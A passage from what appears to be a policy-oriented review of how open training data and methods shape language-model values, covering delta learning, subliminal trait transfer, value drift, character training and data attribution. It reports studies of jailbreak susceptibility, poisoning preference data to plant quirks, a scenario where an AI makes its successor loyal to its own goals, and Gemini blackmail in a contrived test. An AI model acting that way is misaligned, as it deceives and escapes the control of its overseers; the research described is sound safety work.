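| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
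| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it use fewer headings. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it turn nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the training data had more than three.

They then applied the method to Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. They kept Tülu 3's preference prompts but replaced the pool of strong models and the GPT-4o judge with Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on the resulting data raised the model's average over eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's original preference data. The preferred answers were noticeably worse than Tülu 3's, averaging 3.98 out of 5 in GPT-4o's ratings compared with 4.44. Generating the data took about 6 percent of the original computation and saved roughly $10,000 in fees for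 GPT-4o's ratings.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the delta grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter model over those from the 32-billion or 14-billion one.

### What value difference a pair encodes

The paper includes a proof for a much simpler kind of model, a linear classifier, which helps in thinking about values. In that setting each model is a list of numbers, θ, and the average training step moves the student in the direction

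θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

where θ_c is the stronger teacher, θ_r the weaker one, and ‖θ‖ the length of the list when treated as an arrow. Anything the two normalised teachers have in common cancels out in the subtraction. Only their differences reach the student.

If language models behave similarly, a political leaning that both Qwen models share would have little effect at this stage, much as training the Llama model to prefer responses with three headings over others with three barely changed it. But where the two Qwen models differ, training could push the new model well beyond either of them. For example, if the larger model answered a question about assisted dying with four arguments on each side, and the smaller one gave a short answer in favour, training would push towards balance and length, and perhaps away from ever reaching a conclusion, even though nobody chose that combination.

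The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. This is doubtful for Olmo 3 Think, which had learned to imitate one of Alibaba's models before training on the Qwen pairs.

Geng and colleagues read some of their pairs and found that the larger model's answer wasn't consistently better in any one way. Sometimes it got a sum right that the smaller model got wrong, sometimes it gave more detail, and sometimes it showed its reasoning. They didn't examine moral or political answers. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it chose the larger model's answer 80.5 percent of the time, so it would have chosen the smaller model's answer in about 52,000 of the 264,806 pairs. These disagreements made little difference to the average test score, but they could matter a great deal for the trained model's values if they cluster in one subject.

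Their safety tests are the nearest thing to a measurement of values. The figures below are averages over three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals:

| Pair used for DPO | Preferred model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
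| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | – | 79.1 |

The Qwen 3B model is better than the 1.5B model at most things but easier to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student learned this weakness along with the strengths, which would explain its drop of more than 15 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama row the preferred model resisted jailbreaks better than the rejected one, and the student still lost eight points. The researchers suspect that Tülu 3's prompts, which all these runs shared, also contributed to the drops.

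A public body should test both teachers on the values it cares about before pairing them, because the direction of the difference between them is a warning sign, though not a reliable forecast. Delta learning can also reduce dependence on other companies. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, and its average over eight tests rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. An institution with two models of its own could try the same method without an outside teacher.

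### Hidden transfer through harmless data

The borrowed values discussed so far are visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to the trait. If that happened with Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, reading the training data would not reveal every trait the models had learned.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found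 the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and less consistently in open-weight models.

The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a starting model. Two copies of the same model link numbers and animals in the same accidental ways, so training one copy to match the other's numbers can also change which animals it favors. A model from another family has different accidental links, so training it on the same numbers does not have this effect. Because Ai2 trained Olmo 3's base models itself, they do not share a starting point with Qwen or DeepSeek models. The number experiments therefore give little reason to expect hidden transfer from those teachers to Olmo.

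Tülu 3 is a less clear case because only part of its data meets the condition of a shared starting model. Its main teachers, GPT-4o and Claude, do not share a starting model with Llama. But Geng and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant among the models that wrote Tülu 3's preference answers, and Ai2 built the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 from the same base model as that assistant.

Nief and colleagues provide some reassurance, since they found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Where they did find it, it was fragile. A Qwen student named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) as the training, but in only 12.9 percent when the system prompt was empty. The effect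 also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The settings that Lambert and colleagues published for Tülu 3 include no LoRA add-on, which suggests they trained all the parameters.

These results can't rule out hidden transfer in general. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say why the effect is so consistent there. The most exposed developers are probably small laboratories that save money by using LoRA to train one Qwen model on another's answers.

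A student model can learn behavior that is visible in its training data even if it and the teacher don't share a starting model. If DeepSeek R1 declines to discuss a protest and its answer goes into the SFT data, any student trained on that data can learn to decline. Olmo 3's filter for Chinese political values addresses this kind of transfer.

### Replacing the borrowed judgements

Defenders of open recipes can reply that anyone can inspect and replace the borrowed judgements in a public dataset. Someone who distrusts GPT-4o's refusals can read them there, whereas GPT-4o's own training data isn't public. Ai2 reused Tülu 3's safety prompts in Olmo 3 with new answers from DeepSeek R1, so an auditor could match the prompts and list every request that one teacher model refused and the other answered. The list wouldn't explain either company's reasons, but an institution could use it to decide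 each disputed case for itself.

Replacing the judge is the next step, and one experiment suggests that this needn't reduce a model's abilities. Lambert and colleagues had five judges rate the same 10,000 sets of answers and trained a model on each judge's ratings. The model trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3 over the development tests and scored 62.7 for safety. The model trained on ratings from Llama 3.1 405B, which an institution can run on its own computers, averaged 57.2 and scored 62.8 for safety. The experiment doesn't show that the judges have the same values, because none of the tests covered contested questions. Using Llama as the judge also replaces OpenAI's judgement with Meta's, unless the institution changes the standard the judge applies, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did.

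A real replacement would need at least the following:

- **A written standard.** The institution has to decide what it wants before any model can score it, including on contested questions, which Tülu 3's four criteria do not cover.
- **A check on the judge.** People need to rate a sample of answers by the new standard and compare their ratings with the judge's. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65 percent of the time.
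- **New answers to choose from.** A judge can only pick the best of what it sees. If all four candidates refuse a question about drug doses, no change of judge will produce a pair that teaches the model to answer it.
- **New SFT answers.** The model imitates these before it sees any preference pair, so leaving them unchanged leaves the original teacher's refusals in place.

Computing for the final training runs is the smaller expense. The final DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 10 hours on 8 H100 processors, and the final SFT run took 6 hours on 32. Together they used 272 processor-hours, which cost about $540 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model gives about $8,800. Neither figure includes trial runs or the reinforcement learning stage. Rating the answers again with a commercial model as the judge could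 cost about what Ai2 paid, around $10,000.

Writing new answers by hand would take far longer. Tülu 3 has 110,983 safety examples, and at ten minutes each they would take one person about ten working years. Most institutions would write a few thousand themselves and have a model generate the rest in the same style. They would then be relying on a teacher model again, though its output would be based on their own examples.

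The teacher model's terms of use may be an obstacle for a public body that wants to repeat Tülu 3's procedure with new prompts. OpenAI's terms have barred customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with its own, and Anthropic's contain a similar restriction. It isn't clear whether a health service training a model for its own staff would be competing with either company, or whether the terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another organisation made. A public body would want legal advice on both questions before starting.

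Ai2's published checks cover user consent and dataset licences. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared the conversations had not agreed to their use in training. Ettinger and colleagues removed data with non-commercial or unclear licences. These checks don't address companies' terms, which can restrict answers in a dataset even when the dataset has a clear licence.

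Open-weight teachers avoid most of this difficulty. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B and the Qwen 3 models under Apache 2.0. Neither licence restricts training on a model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows it, but requires that the name of any distributed model trained this way begin with "Llama". A public body that wants the fewest legal restrictions may therefore end up using Chinese models as teachers, as Ai2 did for most of Olmo 3 Think. It would then have to decide for itself which of those models' political judgements to filter out.

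## Experiments on shaping values with open models and data

An institution that replaces the judgements in a borrowed recipe with its own needs to know whether the change will affect the finished model, and what else it will alter. Ai2's reports contain few experiments on this. Since 2025, researchers elsewhere have run many more, on refusals, political stances, an assistant's character, and its choices about deception and power. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results may not hold in larger ones.

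### The stage at which stances form

Fine-tuning data can give a model political stances that nobody chose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on either of two public SFT datasets: WildChat, which Tülu 3 also drew on, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. They saved checkpoints throughout training and asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92 percent.

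The team defined drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. People use the WildChat and Alpaca datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also shifted the smaller Llama model's stance on immigration. WildChat raised the probability of neutrality by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9 percent of training steps. Alpaca raised the probability of neutrality by only 0.01 but that of support by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets, where 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

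Bhatia and colleagues then trained the resulting models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three algorithms: DPO, PPO (reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the pairs) and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the frozen reference copy and stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. They concluded that preference training causes little or no drift. That is about right for DPO on UltraFeedback, where no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13. But SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal next to the SFT effect of 0.38 that they stress.

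The researchers attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and length and seldom in the position they take. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on these pairs with either the supporting or the opposing answers preferred. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, a stance that had been unlikely after SFT. PPO hardly changed anything because its KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. An institution that wants to change a model's stance through preference training therefore needs pairs of answers that take opposing positions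 on the issue, and the same pairs can have very different effects under different algorithms.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the AI safety research programme MATS, measures the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct at each stage of training. The researchers used 43,960 questions, each forcing an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A model judge scored how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers ranked the values from these scores. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during SFT and fell again during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed little.

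The two results are probably compatible. Bhatia and colleagues measured positions on political topics, on which ordinary preference pairs rarely disagree. Olmo 3's preference data includes many pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, so DPO has something to learn about refusals even if it has nothing to learn about immigration. (The rise in safety during DPO that Ai2 reported was for Olmo 3 Think, which trained on different pairs.)

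The MATS researchers also found a flaw in the test that affects much research of this kind. For some values, refusals count as the most favourable answers, so a model can score highly on "intellectual property rights", for instance, just by declining a request. The value rankings of Claude models correlated strongly with a general tendency to refuse, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had a strong negative correlation with it. The researchers built a second test without refusals, but values related to safety still tended to rise and fall together. The 265 supposedly separate values may therefore largely reflect a single tendency.

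### Texts about AI in the pretraining data

Language models learn from a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, and varied only the material about AI. In one version they filtered most of it out. In two others they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and chose well in one version and badly in the other.

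The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The team wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The figures show how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
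|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is more informative because its questions had no matching documents. For each question on the left, the team had generated an average of 2,815 documents about good conduct, so a model could do well by repeating what it had learned about that exact scenario. The model did equally well on the right-hand questions, though they came from the same genre of AI safety writing.

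Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using Olmo 3's SFT data and preference pairs made by delta learning. The difference made in pretraining survived. Even when a system prompt told the models to behave well, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI.

Two other results are harder to explain: post-training made the best model slightly worse, and the model trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better afterward than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that Olmo 3's safety data does little about deception or power-seeking because it mostly covers misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They also suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to remove in post-training. They tested neither explanation.

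An institution doesn't have to pretrain a model to use this method. The team also trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic stories. After post-training, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the version that had seen ten times as many stories throughout pretraining. It also lost less capability, with its average over seven tests falling from 49 to 47 percent, compared with 45 percent for the other version. On one science test, its score fell from 85 to 83 percent, while the other version's fell to 74.

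Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, so the team could afford only one per condition. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 45 to 9 percent, but it could account for some of the smaller differences. A choice between two printed options is also weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task with real tools. Reinforcement learning, which the post-training did not include, might erode the effect.

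### Training a chosen character

A public body is more likely to start with a finished assistant and a written description of how it should behave. Companies use a method called character training for this, and they have not published the details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, produced the first open version. They applied it to three small assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. One of the four authors works at Anthropic and another at Ai2, so this is not purely the work of outsiders, but anyone can now repeat the procedure:

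1. **Write a constitution.** The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person for each character. The humorous one, for example, describes itself as willing to tease gently and to joke about its own imperfections.
2. **Collect prompts.** They combined a general dataset with new prompts relevant to each statement. They wrote several by hand and had a larger Llama model produce more.
3. **Train on pairs.** A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered them without it. DPO then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
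4. **Generate self-reflection.** The student answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each. One asked for a Wikipedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values.
5. **Generate conversations with itself.** The student also played both sides of 2,000 ten-turn conversations.
6. **Train on the results.** SFT on these 12,000 texts completed the process.

The last three steps let the model elaborate on its character beyond what the constitution states. The researchers trained 11 characters in each model, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that gives subtly harmful advice on purpose.

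Models describe their own personalities unreliably, so the team tested their behavior instead. It gave a model two traits at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and a judge guessed which trait it had chosen. The team used 25,000 of these choices to calculate an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each trait. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so three models from different companies had developed similar preferences.

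A character is of little use if a user can talk the model out of it. The team trained a classifier to recognise the 11 characters from their answers, then added instructions such as telling the model to stop role-playing and answer as its real self. On average, trained characters survived this better than characters set by a system prompt or by activation steering, a method that alters a model's internal activity while it writes. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue in character after the user asked for more. The figures are the classifier's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

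| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs and self-generated texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of ability except in the harmful character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character and to 47.9 with the flourishing one. They used GLM 4.5 Air as both the teacher and the judge of traits, and they acknowledge that model judges may make the evaluation circular.

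A larger limitation for shaping values is that the method changes a model's manner more than the content of its answers. The paper shows how several versions of Llama respond when asked where to buy steroids. The caring one refuses gently, the sarcastic one mocks the user and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but all of them refuse. A health service that wanted the model to answer such questions could not assume that a new constitution of this kind would make it do so.

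### Tracing a fault to its training pairs

In Tülu 3, refusals weakened after DPO, and Ai2 didn't isolate the cause. Outside researchers later isolated the cause of a similar fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compare the model's checkpoints from before and after DPO. Both checkpoints refused plain harmful requests, but the later one often complied when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

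To find the responsible data, they used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Let a(y) be the average activation of the pre-DPO model over an answer y. They calculated two quantities:

b = average of [ a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO) ]

d = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

The score for each training pair compares two directions. The first, b, represents how the model's behaviour changed, averaged over 150 prompts. The second, d, is the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, b·d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖), which is close to 1 if the pair pushes the model in the direction it moved and negative if it pushes the other way. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a lurid or demeaning request, often one with detailed instructions on tone and format, while the rejected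 answer refused.

A high score is only a correlation, so Xiao and Aranguri edited the data and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. They tested the results on 120 real user prompts that they had not used to build the probe:

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
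| Remove the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not make the model worse at mathematics or instruction-following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. Swapping the labels slightly reduced its mathematical ability. Once the probe existed, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing. The last row is also relevant to borrowed values, because four teacher models accounted for most of this fault. An institution that checked its teachers one by one could have caught it before training.

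In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that often match recognisable concepts, such as refusal or religious language. They looked for features more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones in Dolci, the dataset for Olmo 3, and predicted that DPO would strengthen them. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how much groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). The test prompts came from Dolci too, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar requests.

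As predicted, preference training weakened the model's refusals. Goodfire found similar declines in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own summary, the Llama model was trained on Tülu 3's data, unlike the two Olmo models. Many of the preference pairs responsible for the decline used a fictional setting to excuse a harmful request, and the preferred answer complied.

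The most reliable remedy was to change the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each answer:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign of the penalty rewards a concept instead. Removing data can only stop a model from learning something, whereas this method can raise refusals above their earlier level. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

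Other faults were harder to fix. DPO had made the model more likely to flatter users who proposed meaningless theories of physics, invent web links when asked about sensitive topics, identify which benchmark a question came from, and write a genre of fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish. The team's best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The team found a likely reason why the fan fiction persisted: the SFT data contained many more such stories than the preference data, so cleaning up the preference pairs came too late.

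Goodfire sells a platform for this kind of work, so it has an interest in presenting it favourably, though it discloses which faults it could not fix. Ai2 also benefits from a favourable account. Its article about the project (Ai2, 2026) quotes Goodfire's Leon Bergen, who credits the open pipeline because "we didn't have to guess" which part had caused an effect. Sceptics can repeat the tests because the data and checkpoints are public.

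*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, by MATS researchers, had less success using the training data and the starting model to predict how DPO or SFT would change the model's ranking of values. Most of the predictions were better than chance, but the researchers called the overall results "somewhat inconclusive", partly because a simple shift in refusals explained much of what they had predicted. One prediction failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet training on them made Olmo 3 less safe. The researchers think this happened because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. Delta learning implies that the model should have improved anyway, so the direction of the difference within a pair is not always enough to predict the result.

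### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used Olmo 3 7B to test whether deleting left-leaning training examples makes a model lean less to the left politically. They started from the checkpoint after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the Think SFT data. They measured seven behaviours with 100 questions each, including leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

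They ranked the training examples by their apparent influence on each behaviour, using several methods, including a model judge and probes like Goodfire's. They removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For almost every behaviour, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model use such wording less often. Stripping every bold marker from the training answers also did not reduce how often the model used bold text.

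Ranking the training examples did help in a control experiment, in which Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a model judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9 percent.

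Refusal was the exception among the seven behaviours. Filtering reduced it, training on coding problems alone did not produce it, and putting the flagged examples back into the coding data restored it. The liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides appeared even in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems, which probably contained no arguments about tax or immigration. Rosser and Lee think the base model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. This is plausible because Olmo 3's midtraining data includes Tülu 3's conversations. When Rosser and Lee repeated two of the tests from a checkpoint before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better.

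Odd behaviours may also come from the teacher model. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares the post-training of Gemini and Olmo, and traces two odd behaviours in Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its SFT answers. Deleting answers that visibly show a trait may not remove the trait if the remaining answers came from the same teacher. Accidental patterns in the data can also cause odd behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reject true facts when a question has a particular format, because separate blocks of training data had linked format with content.

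Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the data and a LoRA add-on, and filtering might have more effect with full SFT. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that SFT data determines a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues saw stances change when they used an entirely different dataset and started from different base models. Rosser and Lee removed at most a quarter of their data, and the rest was enough to bring out the same character.

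### What full openness adds to open weights

These studies needed different kinds of access:

| Study | What the researchers used | Would open weights alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama and Qwen base models, general public datasets | Yes, with any suitable public data |
| Maiya and colleagues | Three open-weight assistants and an open-weight teacher | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues | Public pretraining text and code, Olmo 3's post-training data | Only for adding stories after pretraining |
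| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama and Olmo models, Ai2's SFT data and preference pairs | No |
| Goodfire, on OLMo 2 | Checkpoints before and after DPO, the preference pairs | No |
| *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* | Olmo 3's checkpoints at every stage, its post-training data | No |
| Rosser and Lee | Olmo 3's checkpoints before SFT, its SFT data | No |

The four studies marked "No" tried to find out what a model had learned from particular data or stages of training. Without the checkpoints, Xiao and Aranguri could not have known that OLMo 2 became easier to trick only during DPO. Without the preference pairs, they could have trained the fault away but could not have identified the teachers responsible. Whether the base model is fully open matters less for this purpose. Bhalla and colleagues could do much of their work on Llama, whose pretraining data is secret, because Ai2's post-training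 data was public.

For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers took OLMo 2 1B from before DPO and altered about 1 to 2.5 percent of the preference data in Ai2's original recipe, so that the model would favour Italian food, bring up submarines or believe false facts about baking. They could then compare models that acquired a quirk during DPO with models that acquired it from extra training afterwards. Researchers who have just a developer's open-weight assistant can only add the quirk afterwards. A researcher could insert a moral position in the same way, although the quirks in this study are not values.

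Fully open data also allows research on pretraining, where retraining is expensive. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the team looked for the origins of Olmo's social reasoning, including its handling of everyday moral choices. The team used influence functions, which estimate how much a single document affected an answer. Confirming such estimates still requires a retraining experiment.

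Pretraining experiments are easier to repeat on smaller models. In November 2026 Ai2 released five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight processors. That is about 200 processor-hours, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues needed for each run. The largest takes about a week on 128 processors. A university could therefore repeat an experiment many times on the smallest model and measure how much the results vary by chance, though a model that small may have few values worth measuring.

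A full release is useful for such experiments only if others can run it. Ai2 reported in October 2026 that Google had recreated the training run for Olmo 3 7B on its own hardware with different software. Google is not a typical outsider, but the result suggests that the published materials include everything essential to that run.

### Which findings identify causes

Refusal is the value that outsiders understand best. Xiao and Aranguri changed particular preference pairs, retrained from the same checkpoint, and tested the resulting model on new prompts and for side effects. Rosser and Lee removed refusals by taking out data and restored them by putting it back, and Bhalla and colleagues predicted a decline in refusals before it happened. Together, these experiments show which choice changes which value. A regulator could use them, for instance, to require developers to look for preference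 pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request.

The evidence on political stances has more gaps. Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels in their synthetic preference pairs, which gives good causal evidence that DPO can move a stance in a chosen direction. But the pairs covered all 11 topics, so the experiment can't show whether training on immigration alone would also change answers about abortion. Their comparison of WildChat with Alpaca is weaker causal evidence, because the datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote the answers and in much else, and any of these might explain the difference in neutrality.

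Tice and colleagues isolated their cause well, since only the texts about AI differed between models, but they could not predict its effect. After post-training, a model trained with added stories of misaligned AI behaved better than one trained without added stories. Nobody expected this, and an institution that relied on the base-model results would have guessed wrong.

Open character training mostly shows that a character can be changed. The researchers replaced whole constitutions and never removed individual statements to see what each contributed, so someone who wants a model to be less deferential but equally kind would have to use trial and error. The only component they tested separately was the self-generated texts, which clearly make a character harder to dislodge.

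The gap is widest for the most contested values. A hospital that wants a different policy on drug questions can find the relevant refusals, rewrite them and expect the model's answers to change, whereas a parliament that objects to a model's political lean has no comparable method. It could replace all the SFT answers or train on pairs of answers that disagree about each issue, but it would then have to measure the model again to find out what else had changed.

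## Public institutions that have trained their own models

Apertus was meant for general use, unlike the models from the experiments on values described so far, which were built for research. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technology institute in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025 as a general assistant, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it towards a statement of values that they had drafted themselves. They also pretrained the base models, whereas Tülu 3 started from a company's model.

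*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the whole procedure and was released with the data and code. It is good evidence that public institutions can write a value standard and build a training process around it, but much weaker evidence that the process made the model follow the standard.

### What Apertus took from earlier recipes

The first release went through SFT and then preference training, with no RLVR. About 576,000 of the 4.18 million SFT examples come from Ai2's OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 datasets, including 298,556 WildChat conversations and 10,793 examples from CoCoNot. Most of the preference prompts also come from OLMo 2. The Swiss team removed test questions from the training data with a procedure close to Tülu 3's. The procedure also caught hundreds of translated test problems.

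The Swiss team adapted Constitutional AI, a technique that the company Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model scores or revises answers according to written principles. The report names no company that privately helped the team with this step.

The Swiss team reused Ai2's data under stricter legal rules than Ai2's own. It accepted only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use, and dropped sources whose owners had opted out of AI training. The team trained an early checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model on Tülu 3's data with and without the licence filter. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the report, shows that the filter lowered the average over 13 tests from 0.466 to 0.435, almost entirely because of a lower score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. A public body bound by similar rules may therefore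 not get the published results from a published recipe.

The list of SFT sources also lacks WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which supplied most of Tülu 3's safety examples. This difference is relevant when comparing the two models' refusals.

The Swiss team had to supply a value standard, a method for finding contested questions and a judge that scores answers by a particular community's principles, because Ai2's recipes contained none of these.

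### The Swiss AI Charter

The Swiss AI Charter has eleven articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, and fills a little over two pages. Much of it could appear in any developer's guidelines. The model should be helpful, harmless and honest, separate facts from speculation, refuse violent or illegal requests, and refer people in crisis to professional help. Article 10 forbids self-preservation and power-seeking.

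Other clauses are recognisably Swiss. Under Article 7, the model should prefer consensus to "winner-take-all outcomes", favour local, decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". This preference for gradual change is political, and a user who wants to replace private health insurance in a single reform could reasonably call it conservative, even though the same article requires the model to present information neutrally.

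After writing the Charter, the researchers surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and a laboratory at ETH. They kept the roughly 88 percent who passed an attention check. Each respondent read every article and said how far chatbots should follow it. Agreement ranged from 92.6 to 99.4 percent across the articles, excluding neutral answers. Support was strongest for Article 4, on preventing harm, which 91.3 percent said chatbots should always follow.

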